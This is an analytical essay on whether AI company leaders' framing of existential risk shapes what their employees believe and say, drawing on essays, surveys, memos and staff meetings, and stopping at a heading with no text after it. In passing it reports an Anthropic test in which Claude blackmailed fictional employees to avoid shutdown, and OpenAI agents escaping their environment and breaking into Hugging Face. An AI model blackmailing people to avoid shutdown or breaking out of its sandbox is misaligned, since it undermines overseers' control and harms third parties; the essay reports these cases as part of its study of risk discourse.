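# How AI company leaders' framing of risk shapes what their employees say

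## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

The heads of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies often discuss, in essays, interviews and staff meetings, what could go wrong with the technology they are building. This plausibly influences their employees, who may come to worry about the same risks as their leader, give those risks similar probabilities, and avoid the subjects their leader avoids. Such influence would matter because outsiders treat employees as witnesses. A warning of catastrophe from several hundred engineers should count for much more if each has examined the evidence than if they are all repeating one person's opinion.

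Three companies matter most here. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit and makes ChatGPT. He has called superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The tone has since become more optimistic, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used to give every new employee a history of the atomic bomb, according to a book on the industry cited in VandeHei's *How to think about the AI gods* (2026). Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, the laboratory he sold to Google. Its staff work under both Hassabis and Google's executives,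 so "the leader's view" is harder to identify there.

Meta and xAI are contrasting cases. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has for years played down talk of extinction, while xAI's founder, Elon Musk, has put the risk as high as 20%. If leaders influence what employees say as much as the claim implies, Meta employees should talk about risk differently from Anthropic employees.

### The terms

*Framing* means choosing which risks to name, how to describe them and what remedy to offer, so that some conclusions look natural and others odd. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines it similarly for news coverage. A frame makes some parts of reality more noticeable, and so promotes one account of what the problem is, what caused it, who or what is in the wrong, and how to fix it. Entman's example comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who told people that a disease was expected to kill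 600 and offered two programs. One would save 200 people for certain; the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% chose the certain option. When the experimenters described the same option as 400 deaths, 22% chose it.

Chief executives seldom use such neat pairs, but a single sentence can still frame the issue. "Powerful AI is coming whatever we do, so careful people had better build it first" contains a problem, a cause and a solution. An employee who thinks nobody should build powerful AI has to dispute all three before making a proposal. However, Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced the audience, and this applies equally to executives' essays and their employees.

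*Anchoring* is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they heard beforehand. Psychologists have produced this effect in many experiments. Suppose an engineer who would have put the risk at 5% hears the chief executive say 25% at an all-hands meeting, and the next day says 15%, without having learned any new facts or heard any arguments.

*Voice* is raising a concern or dissenting opinion at work, to colleagues, superiors or the public, and *silence* is holding back a relevant concern or opinion. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) uses the words more narrowly, for what employees tell or don't tell the people above them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about risk (Fortune, 2026). His warnings since then are voice, and any he held back earlier to avoid harming Google were silence. A large company may also have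 many employees who say nothing because they have no opinion, and they are not silent in this sense.

*p(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how to make AI systems do what people intend, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which has no deadline and covers whatever one counts as very bad. The two figures therefore aren't directly comparable, although Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) prints them close together.

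Surveys ask everyone the same question, but that helps less than one would hope. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that in one of the largest surveys, researchers' estimates of the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" ranged from 0% to 100%. Fortune (2026) reports that in an earlier survey, from 2022, the typical answer was 5% to a general question of this kind and 10% to one specifically about losing control of advanced AI. The narrower question ought to have drawn the lower number, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could end humanity. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in a later round because many questions seemed to assume the outlook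 of people already worried about extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A p(doom) is therefore an imprecise measure, and if an employee's figure rises by five points after a leader's speech, a change in the question's wording could account for it.

### Belief, speech and agenda

The claim that leaders shape what employees say can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

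In the belief version, leaders change what staff think. An engineer joins with a p(doom) of 3%, reads the chief executive's essays, hears the same argument from colleagues, and two years later sincerely holds 15%. In the speech version, the engineer's estimate stays the same, whether it is 3% or 50%, but the engineer learns to say something close to what the chief executive says. In the agenda version, leaders affect which subjects staff discuss. Staff might argue freely every day about how soon AI systems will design their own successors, while nobody asks whether the company should exist.

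Entman describes an agenda of this kind in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War. Politicians and journalists argued over whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait lay outside "the bounds of acceptable discourse", and hardly anyone publicized it, so those in power felt little pressure to consider it. People in such a debate may not feel silenced, because they are constantly arguing about the options it does include.

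The best direct evidence from the AI companies bears on the agenda version. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies at the time, and four had left one. The interviews were about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors. All the company researchers reported regular internal discussion of it. One said that leaders raise such worries unprompted and encourage staff to think about them. Another said that even colleagues who do not believe in human-level AI have these discussions, because they are "encouraged by the top", whereas someone at a university might lose funding. An academic participant mentioned the risk of being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

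If that account is right, a leader can get employees to discuss a subject without persuading them to share the leader's view. But the sample is small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most did not take part. The study also records what employees think caused the discussions, and they may be wrong. Encouragement to discuss one danger is also weak evidence about whether any others are off limits.

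At least one insider doubts that leaders have much influence over what their employees believe. In the comments on *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter is surprised that lab heads can speak publicly of extinction while most of their own staff apparently don't take them seriously. An OpenAI employee replies that this is normal. The employee says that it is very hard for leadership to make employees believe specific things, that for most people a job is just a job, and that a company that doubles in size every year, as OpenAI roughly had, will split into small groups that keep the culture of former employers such as Google or Amazon. This is one person's impression of one company, but it is a reason not to assume that staff simply adopt their chief executive's views.

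Telling belief from speech is harder still. *Existential risk from AI survey results* contains an unusually frank example. The researcher who ran the survey was known to think the risk high, and wondered afterwards whether an earlier discussion had anchored the respondents or whether they had shaded their answers to suit a colleague. An anchored respondent believes the higher number and an obliging one does not, yet they fill in the form identically. (A commenter had not expected such influences to matter as much as they seemed to, and guessed that several small effects had combined, among them chance and people's knowledge of who was asking.)

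Each version therefore needs a different test. A promise of anonymity should reveal the speech version, since people can then say what they actually think. It won't reveal the belief version, because people whose beliefs have changed will say the same thing in private. Testing the agenda version requires open-ended questions, because a person may well answer "10%" when asked about extinction and never mention it otherwise. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a picture very different from the usual one of a field fixated on extinction.

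### What else could produce agreement

Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. In the passage TechSpot quotes, he says that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes well and believe they must get there first because no one else will act responsibly. The two companies would look roughly like this if employees had absorbed their chief executives' outlook, but they could also look like this if no employee had ever listened to a chief executive.

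One reason employees agree with their leader is *selection*, meaning that a company hires and keeps people who already share the leader's view. Participants in the interviews by Field and colleagues mentioned "deep believers" who leave universities for the labs, and the OpenAI employee on LessWrong wrote that many people worried about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, while others join, find the stress too much and leave. If selection explains the agreement, new staff should already hold the leader's view when they are hired, whereas if the leader influences them, they should arrive with varied views and move towards the leader's over time. Testing this requires following the same people, because departures alone can make long-serving staff look more uniform than recruits even if nobody changes their mind. Selection can also involve influence, since an applicant may have chosen the company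 because of the chief executive's essays, in which case the leader did shape the workforce's opinion, but before hiring.

Leaders and staff may also be reacting to the same events. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that the company paused part of its development work. Employees didn't need a leader to tell them this was alarming. If events drive opinion, views should shift when the event happens, at several companies at once, and most among the people who saw it up close, whether or not their own leader has spoken. If leaders drive opinion, the shift should follow the leader's speech and stay mostly inside one company. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according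 to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. That is very near Hubinger's figure, though the two work under different chief executives, which is weak evidence for common causes over deference to either leader. It is weak because leaders' essays also circulate at rival companies, and because an event still needs an interpretation, which a leader may be the first to offer.

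Contracts and the fear of dismissal can also keep employees quiet, however their leader frames the risks. If so, employees should say different things anonymously than under their own names, and different things once they have left and no longer stand to lose by speaking. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a Movchan Agency poll in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned blacklisting in the industry and 40% the loss of equity. An agency poll of AI workers in general is weak evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, provides more direct evidence, reporting from more than two dozen unnamed sources that employees at several leading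 companies think their executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are. People who talk to reporters are not a random sample, but this finding counts somewhat against the belief version of the claim, under which staff would end up about as alarmed as their leader.

Comparing anonymous with signed opinion is a limited test of whether employees are hiding dissent. In the list copied by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signatures on a July 2026 staff statement about pacing AI development were anonymous. Amodei also signed the statement, so a withheld name need not signal dissent from the boss. Some research summarized by SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, suggests that apathy may be a more common reason for silence than fear. People who say nothing because they expect nothing to change have little reason to use an anonymous channel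 either, so the comparison will miss them.

Finally, the influence may run the other way, from staff to leaders. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist, argues that so few people can build the best models that companies cannot risk losing them, which gives researchers real power over executives. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports two possible examples. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had openly criticized, and employees say they helped push the company towards working with state lawmakers on regulation. If staff influence leaders, their statements should come before the leader's change of position, and the leader should move furthest where the discontented employees are hardest to replace. Dates are the obvious evidence, but public dates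 can mislead, since a leader may have floated the idea in a private meeting months earlier. OpenAI's spokesperson instead gave Curi a version of the common-events explanation, saying that the company's policy positions are ultimately driven by what it sees in its own technology.

These explanations do not exclude one another, and several probably apply to most employees at once. An experiment could separate them. A company would send a randomly chosen half of its staff a memo giving the chief executive's probability of catastrophe, and send the other half the same memo without the number. It would then anonymously ask everyone for their own estimate and, in an open question, for their worries. AI companies already have much of what they would need to do this. For example, xAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), includes surveying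 employees for their views on important future developments in AI. Yet no published experiment seems to have varied an AI company leader's message and measured the effect on that company's staff. The case therefore has to rest on indirect evidence: what leaders wrote, how laboratory subjects respond to a number they have just heard, how employees behave in other industries, and what AI company staff have signed, said or regretted not saying.

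## What leaders have said in public: essays, interviews and mission statements

Leaders' public texts are the easiest evidence to check, since anyone can read them and most are dated. They can show how a leader framed the risks of AI and roughly when that framing changed, but not whether staff adopted it. Chief executives write essays for investors, lawmakers, customers and job applicants as well as for their own engineers, and some of those engineers will never read them. They also write for staff alone, as Amodei did in an internal memo in 2022. Still, the public texts make it possible to test whether employees follow their leader. If they do, they should worry about the same dangers, favor the same remedies and dismiss the same opinions.

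### Altman: from extinction to access

In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman published two blog posts about superhuman machine intelligence. The first, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, called it probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. The machine would not need to hate people, he argued, and would remove them because they were in the way of its goal, much as we wash bacteria off our hands. He gave no probability and found it difficult to have a strong opinion on whether such a machine was ten years away or a hundred. But he called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to believe, as he said many people do, that such a machine would be very dangerous but will never arrive or is definitely far off.

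In the second post, reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts machine intelligence*, Altman proposed regulation. He asked governments to watch for anyone training such a system, fund safety research, and require safeguards such as computers cut off from any network. Ideally, the rules would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Much of the later case for OpenAI and Anthropic is already in that phrase. Once people see some developers as the good guys, they naturally ask how to help them get there first, and asking whether anyone should build the system at all seems odd. Altman said nothing about jobs, but he did say that a happy outcome was possible and not the default.

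At the end of the second post, Sam Altman thanks seven people for reading drafts and singles out Dario Amodei. The future heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore discussing the same arguments before either ran an AI company. This complicates any comparison between their employees. If staff at both companies describe extinction in similar terms, they may have picked up those terms from a small circle of people who read one another's drafts, and from the books that circle recommended, rather than from either leader at work.

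Altman could also be flippant. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, quotes him telling a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but there would be great companies in the meantime. Taken literally, this puts the probability of doom above one half. The remark was surely at least partly a joke, but he also told the audience that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research.

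In January 2023, Altman's company had just released ChatGPT. During StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023), the interviewer admitted that three years earlier everyone had taken his predictions for hyperbole. The headline of Bove (2023), *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT*, used his remark that the bad case was lights out for all of us. The rest of his answer, which is less well known, appears in the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. He said that an AI would not wake up and decide to be evil, and that "traditional AI safety thinkers" reveal more about themselves than they intend when they imagine what such a system will be like. He added that the case he could see clearly was accidental misuse, and that it was hard to overstate the importance of safety work.

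Altman used the point about evil machines in 2015 to make the danger more believable, but in 2023 he used it against the people who had been warning of the danger longest. A commenter on the transcript objected that he was arguing against a view of AI models that nobody in the field holds. An OpenAI employee listening to him could conclude that it was fine to say everyone might die, but better not to sound like the people who had been saying so for years.

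A month later, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman's fullest statement of strategy from that period. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that is generally smarter than humans. Altman warned of misuse, drastic accidents, social disruption, an unsafe race between developers, a superintelligence with the wrong goals, and a dictatorship that gets superintelligence first. Again, the essay gave no probabilities. He noted that some people in the field consider the risks fictitious, but said OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". His main remedy was to release successively stronger systems so that society could adjust gradually. He also wanted independent audits, public standards for when to stop training a system, and coordination among developers to slow down at critical moments.

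Altman placed OpenAI between people who thought the risks imaginary and people who wanted to stop AI altogether. He was polite to the first group and answered the second in one sentence, saying that because the benefits are so great, stopping forever is neither possible nor desirable. The word "forever" makes this easy to accept, since few people propose a permanent halt. The sentence did not address the more common proposal, which is to stop until someone knows how to control such systems. Yet an employee who favored a temporary slowdown could have quoted the same document in support.

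In June 2025 Altman published "The Gentle Singularity", whose title refers to the moment when AI starts to improve faster than people can follow. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes most of its main passages and argues with them in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. Altman wrote that the takeoff had started, that living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable", and that people can adapt to almost anything. He mentioned serious challenges only towards the end, where he proposed first solving alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people collectively want in the long run. The next step would be to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, and to keep any person, company or country from having too much of it.

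Mowshowitz objects that nobody can adapt to being killed, and that Altman lists "solve alignment" as a step without suggesting that it might be hard. A short essay about the benefits of AI need not contain a safety plan, but readers can still learn from what it omits. In 2015 Altman described how humanity might be wiped out, whereas in 2025 he described a future in which people still love their families and swim in lakes. An OpenAI employee who expected a catastrophe would now have to dispute that whole picture before discussing any particular risk.

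OpenAI's own documents became milder too. The risks that Altman had treated as existential in 2023 became "potentially catastrophic" in OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes disagreement about the company's products to different expectations of how AI will advance. People who expect sudden jumps saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while people who expect steady progress saw a chance to learn. OpenAI takes the second view, in which releasing products helps safety. This explanation is more respectful to critics than Altman's joke about safety thinkers, but it turns their objection to a particular release into a general theory of progress that the company has already considered and rejected. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), Altman explained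 why he worries more about AI persuading people by accident than about AI taking over on purpose.

The change was complete by the spring of 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) presented the future as a choice between a handful of companies controlling superintelligence and ordinary people holding that power. He named engineered pathogens and cyberattacks as risks and still wanted work on alignment, but he did not mention extinction. He also called OpenAI's nervousness in 2019 about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, "a misplaced worry". In May he backed away from his earlier predictions of job losses. In June, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), again made concentrated power the main danger and wide access the main remedy, though they also proposed an international organization that could, among other things, slow development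 when needed.

If the worst outcome is a few people controlling AI, then giving it to everyone is the safe choice. An employee who wants to withhold a dangerous model can then look like someone who wants to hoard power. That employee could still quote Altman, who wrote that there may be times when OpenAI has to solve serious safety problems before going further, and that it may have to give up some of its users' freedom for the sake of resilience.

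The essays don't establish why he changed. He may have been persuaded by OpenAI's record of releasing several generations of models without a catastrophe, which is some reason to trust gradual release but little evidence about far more capable systems. He may also have had a commercial motive, since OpenAI sells wide access. Both motives could have played a part.

### What the companies put in their mission statements

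Unlike a chief executive's essay or blog post, which is one person's opinion, a mission statement or charter is supposed to bind the company, including the chief executive. Employees can therefore quote it back at management.

In its charter, which Euronews (2026) dates to 2018, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any other project that shares its values, cares about safety and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." The company made this promise because it fears a race that leaves no time for safety precautions. An employee who thought OpenAI should stand aside for a rival could therefore say so and still be loyal to the charter. But OpenAI also writes that it must be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI turns out, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".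 This makes it harder for an employee to hold that the company should do only safety research, since that view contradicts its founding strategy.

In his principles of April 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it must work with governments and other developers before proceeding. The principles don't include OpenAI's earlier promise to help a rival that was ahead. The new wording covers more situations because it doesn't depend on a rival's progress. But it's unclear exactly when it applies, whereas the old promise included an example of what would trigger it.

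OpenAI's nonprofit has to describe its mission every year to the US tax authorities. Fortune (2026) reported that the company removed all safety language from this description when it restructured as a for-profit business, and that every earlier filing had included the word "safely". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026), which collects the wording for each year from 2016 to 2024, shows that the word appeared only in the 2022 and 2023 filings. The earlier filings mentioned safety in other words. OpenAI wrote from the start that it wanted to help the world build safe AI, and in 2021 it changed this to building and deploying safe AI itself. The 2024 filing, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, cut the description to one sentence, which gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

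The word "safely" appeared in the company's tax filings for two years, though some mention of safety had been there for eight. The sentence that remains is nearly the same as the mission sentence in the charter, which never included "safely". The company may have wanted to play down safety, or someone may have replaced an untidy paragraph with the official wording. In either case, the filing is poor evidence of what employees absorb, because hardly anyone reads a company's tax return before joining. Staff who noticed the change probably learned of it from news coverage that suggested it was significant.

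Anthropic's nearest equivalent, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), is longer and much more tentative. The company admits that almost everyone who has claimed to be working on one of history's biggest developments has been wrong, "often laughably so", and that its own work may have biased it. The two main dangers it names are that nobody knows how to make very capable systems behave well, and that rapid progress will disrupt employment and the balance of power and set off careless races. It describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing safety methods are nearly enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a large research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI.

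Anthropic attaches no probabilities to these scenarios. It writes that it should act as though the pessimistic one might be true until it has enough evidence against it. If that scenario is true, the company's job is to sound the alarm, and if the truth is only slightly better, the job might include "halting AI progress in the meantime". The range of opinion Anthropic endorses is so wide that an employee could believe alignment is easy or impossible and still agree with the official text. The range is narrower on what to do now. Anthropic argues that safety research needs the largest models, so a safety-minded company has to build them. This argument leads to the same conclusion in every scenario until there is strong evidence for the worst one.

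Employees can also learn from the document what their colleagues think. It says that many of "us at Anthropic" have long expected very rapid progress, and that most have become more convinced of it. In June 2026, OpenAI's leaders similarly said it was "our internal belief" that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. Such statements may influence new employees more than arguments would, because anyone who disagrees will expect to be in a minority. But they may also be true. Anthropic's founders had worked on the research behind the expectation of rapid progress, so they had reason to believe it without encouragement.

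### Amodei and "doomerism"

Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) is about what could go right. He later said that he wanted to give people something inspiring to fight for, and that he had imagined a world that had dealt with the risks and used AI to make great advances in medicine, economic development and peace. Mowshowitz thinks the essay, like Altman's "The Gentle Singularity", mostly dismisses the hard part. But Amodei wrote a companion essay about the risks 15 months later, while Altman has not written one like it since 2015.

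Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asks the reader to imagine that a country of 50 million geniuses suddenly appears, and to list what a national security adviser would worry about. The geniuses might have hostile aims of their own. They might help terrorists make weapons, or help a dictator or a rogue company seize power. They might put huge numbers of people out of work, or change the world so fast that something else breaks. Amodei says AI this capable could be one or two years away, and that AI could disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He gives no numbers for catastrophe, though he calls misalignment a real risk with "a measurable probability of happening".

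Before he gets to the dangers, he gives three rules for discussing them. The first is to avoid doomerism, which he defines in two senses. The narrow sense is the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls both false and self-fulfilling. The broad sense, which he says is the one he means, is thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He has in mind some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024, who in his view used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He expected a backlash and believes it came.

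By this definition, a doomer is someone who talks about risk in a certain manner. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 60% and argues for it soberly, with data, is not one, and Amodei explicitly praises people who have thought about the risks analytically for years. But he later attributes a specific technical argument to "many who adopt the doomerism", that training will inevitably teach powerful systems to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Someone could argue that soberly too. He then rejects the idea that misalignment is inevitable "or even probable, from first principles". His criticism may therefore apply to the 60% researcher after all, if the estimate comes from theory rather than experiments.

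In Amodei's opinion, people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat arguments turn out wrong. He may well be right, but the claim also flatters his own staff, who do build AI systems every day, and gives them a reason to discount critics who don't.

He still treats a wide range of concerns as legitimate, and an Anthropic employee who read him would be unlikely to think extinction an embarrassing subject. He thinks a model might conclude from its reading that exterminating humanity is justified because humans eat animals, or might decide that it is in a video game and must defeat all other players. He also reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, blackmailed fictional employees in a test when it believed they would shut it down.

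Anthropic's chief executive proposes only limited remedies. He recommends laws that require companies to be open about their safety work, and export controls to keep advanced chips from autocracies, which might buy time for "a slight moderation" in pace. He calls stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", since other companies or authoritarian governments would carry on. He allows that much stronger action may one day be warranted if the evidence of danger becomes stronger and more specific, so his position isn't flatly opposed to *Core views*, which also made a halt depend on evidence. But in 2023 Anthropic had listed halting progress as something it might have to work for, and in January 2026 he told readers that it could not be done.

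Amodei asks for stronger evidence from people who think catastrophe is likely than from people who think a halt is impossible. He distrusts the prediction of doom because it rests on a general argument about incentives, and such arguments often fail. But his own prediction that nobody can stop AI also rests on a general argument about incentives, and he suggests that AI's creation was probably inevitable once humanity invented the transistor. His argument may still be the better one, because people have watched companies and governments compete many times and have never observed a superintelligence.

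Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei is plainly using "doomerism" as a slur. Amodei's definition partly counts against this, since he took care to say that he meant a style of thinking. The objection is stronger when applied to how listeners understand the word, because many people already used "doomer" for anyone with a high p(doom), and they will not all adopt Amodei's narrower sense. An employee who hears that the boss dislikes doomerism may keep quiet about a high estimate that the boss would have been happy to discuss. Amodei's own style doesn't make the distinction clearer either, since he opens with a film about aliens, names a chapter after a line spoken by a murderous computer in another film, and closes by writing about humanity's soul.

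If Anthropic employees take their cue from the essay, they should talk freely about extinction, prefer experimental evidence to theory, and seldom argue in public for stopping. Surveying them only on p(doom) would not test most of this prediction. The survey would also have had to take place soon after the essay appeared, because by July 2026 Amodei had signed the staff statement on pacing.

Even if staff opinion matched the essay perfectly, that wouldn't show who influenced whom. Amodei thanks "very many of the staff at Anthropic" for their comments on drafts, so some of the phrases that employees now seem to repeat after him may have come from them.

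### Hassabis, the dismissive leaders and the call for calmer language

Hassabis has told interviewers that the risk is "non-zero" and has declined to be more specific. This is reasonable if one thinks nobody knows enough to give a figure, but it conveys almost no information, since people who put the risk at 0.1% and at 90% can both agree with it. He has been clearer about the remedy, saying at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that he would favor a slower pace of development. Amodei published his essay the same month. For the first half of 2026, a Google DeepMind employee who wanted to slow down was therefore agreeing with the chief executive, while an Anthropic employee with the same opinion was disagreeing with theirs. If leaders affect what staff feel able to say, this difference should be visible in what the two groups said before the summer, when leaders at several companies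 began to speak about pacing.

Other leaders treat talk of AI risk as the problem. Zuckerberg called doomsday scenarios irresponsible as early as 2017, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has complained that such talk does harm. In his essay, Amodei writes that Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, believes, as Amodei understands it, that AI systems simply will not do dangerous things unprompted. A worried employee at these companies would first have to argue that the topic is worth discussing. Self-selection makes the comparison with Meta somewhat less reliable, since a researcher who was very worried about extinction would have had little reason to apply there and might well have gone to Anthropic.

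In April 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, called on the AI industry to tone down its rhetoric. Altman published his new principles, which use gentler language, the same month. Most of the texts above discuss what AI might do, and readers can only infer from them which opinions are welcome, but Lehane spoke directly about how people should talk. There is no sign that he meant to stop employees from raising concerns with one another. But his appeal to the industry included OpenAI's own staff, and an employee drafting a public post about catastrophic risk would now know that a senior colleague thought there was already too much alarming talk.

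### The numbers

Leaders have given far fewer probabilities than their reputation suggests.

| Leader | Date | Stated probability | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | June 2015 | No number; "probably most likely" | AI leads to "the end of the world" |
| Altman | January 2023 | None | "Lights out for all of us" |
| Amodei | 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization |
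| Musk | 2025 | Up to 20% | Human annihilation |
| Hassabis | 2025 | No number; "non-zero" | Catastrophe caused by AI |
| Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Amodei | January 2026 | No number; "measurable" | AI systems turn out to have dangerous aims |

Between 2023 and 2025, Amodei's estimate of the risk from AI seems to have moved from a range to the top of that range. He may have become more worried, but his later wording was looser, so he could have given both answers without changing his mind. Musk gave a similar-sounding figure for a much worse outcome.

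Employees are unlikely to remember these distinctions. They will remember that Amodei said 25% and compare it with their own number for whatever outcome they have in mind. This hardly matters for anchoring, because a number can shift an estimate even when it was given in answer to a slightly different question. It matters more that Amodei is the only one of the three main leaders who has given a number, while Altman and Hassabis have described the risk only in words. If hearing a leader's figure has a strong effect, employees' estimates should therefore cluster between 10% and 25% at Anthropic and be more scattered at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

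## How leaders address their staff: memos, meetings and hiring

Employees at an AI company can avoid the chief executive's essays more easily than all-hands meetings, internal messages and job interviews. Anthropic is the easiest company to study here, partly because Amodei has publicly explained how he addresses staff. Altman and Hassabis may talk to their employees quite differently, so findings about Anthropic can't be assumed to hold for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

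### The Vision Quests

Amodei speaks to the whole company for an hour every two weeks, a routine he described to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. Employees call the talks Dario Vision Quests, a name he resisted because it made him sound as if he were going off to smoke peyote. He brings a document of three or four pages and talks through a few topics, such as Anthropic's models and products, the rest of the industry, and geopolitics. He tells staff what he and the other leaders think, then takes questions. A large fraction of the company attends, in person or online.

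Amodei said that he spends a third of his time, perhaps 40%, on the company's culture. Anthropic then had 2,500 employees, too many for him to explain its purpose and strategy to each one individually, but he thought that speaking to staff directly achieved things that a message passed down through six levels of management could not. Speaking directly also prevents managers who disagree with him from softening the message before their staff hear it. An employee who attends all his talks to staff spends about 26 hours a year listening to him, much longer than it takes to read everything he has published about AI risk.

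Amodei's talks, memos and essays have established several beliefs that people at Anthropic treat as obvious, according to Washington Post reporting from November 2026, reprinted in part in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). These include that nothing will stop AI from overtaking humans, that America has to hold back China's progress in AI, and that Claude may be conscious. The reporters spoke with over a dozen people who know the company's culture, some of them current or former staff. But the list is the reporters' summary, and people who agree to discuss an employer anonymously may feel more strongly about it than their colleagues do, so the list is better evidence of what people at Anthropic keep talking about than of how many of them agree.

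By stating these beliefs, a leader can make some subjects easier to raise and others harder, possibly in the same talk. If AI that surpasses humans is coming regardless, proposing not to build it seems pointless, and the belief about China implies that a slowdown could also be dangerous. The belief about Claude has the opposite effect. At many companies, an engineer who wondered aloud whether the product had feelings would get odd looks, but at Anthropic the question is apparently respectable.

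Amodei told Patel that at Anthropic "everyone is on the same page about the mission" and debates how best to accomplish it. This is close to the agenda version of the claim. What employees can debate depends on what he counts as the mission. If it is only to make AI turn out well for humanity, an employee could argue that Anthropic should stop training large models and still be on the same page. If it includes building the most advanced models to influence everyone else, that employee is disputing something colleagues consider settled.

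Amodei seems to lean towards the second meaning. In October 2026 he replied publicly to Nathan Calvin, an outside critic who had listed actions by Anthropic that seemed at odds with its stated concern for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprinted the reply and praised him for answering at length. Amodei accepted that some of the actions were mistakes, but defended the company's basic strategy of raising standards across the industry by example, which he said works far better for a company at the frontier. If he answers his own staff in the same way, they can expect a serious hearing and sometimes a concession, but probably not a change of strategy. That may be because he has heard the objections many times and thinks they are wrong.

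A leader also influences the agenda by showing interest. The Information published a profile of Amodei in August 2026, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated as *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). In it, senior managers compare his attention to a lighthouse beam that lights up one part of the company at a time. That summer his attention was on a group of economists whom Anthropic employs to study the singularity's economic effects. They presented a rough model in which a slow singularity added half a percentage point to American economic growth and left employment fairly stable, while a fast one added four points and raised unemployment considerably. Amodei said this matched what he already thought.

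He may have been right. But economists who know what result the chief executive expects may also choose assumptions that produce it, without being dishonest, and a rough model leaves them many assumptions to choose. The episode does show that his interest got the subject considered at the top of the company, which didn't require anyone to change their mind.

### How staff answer back

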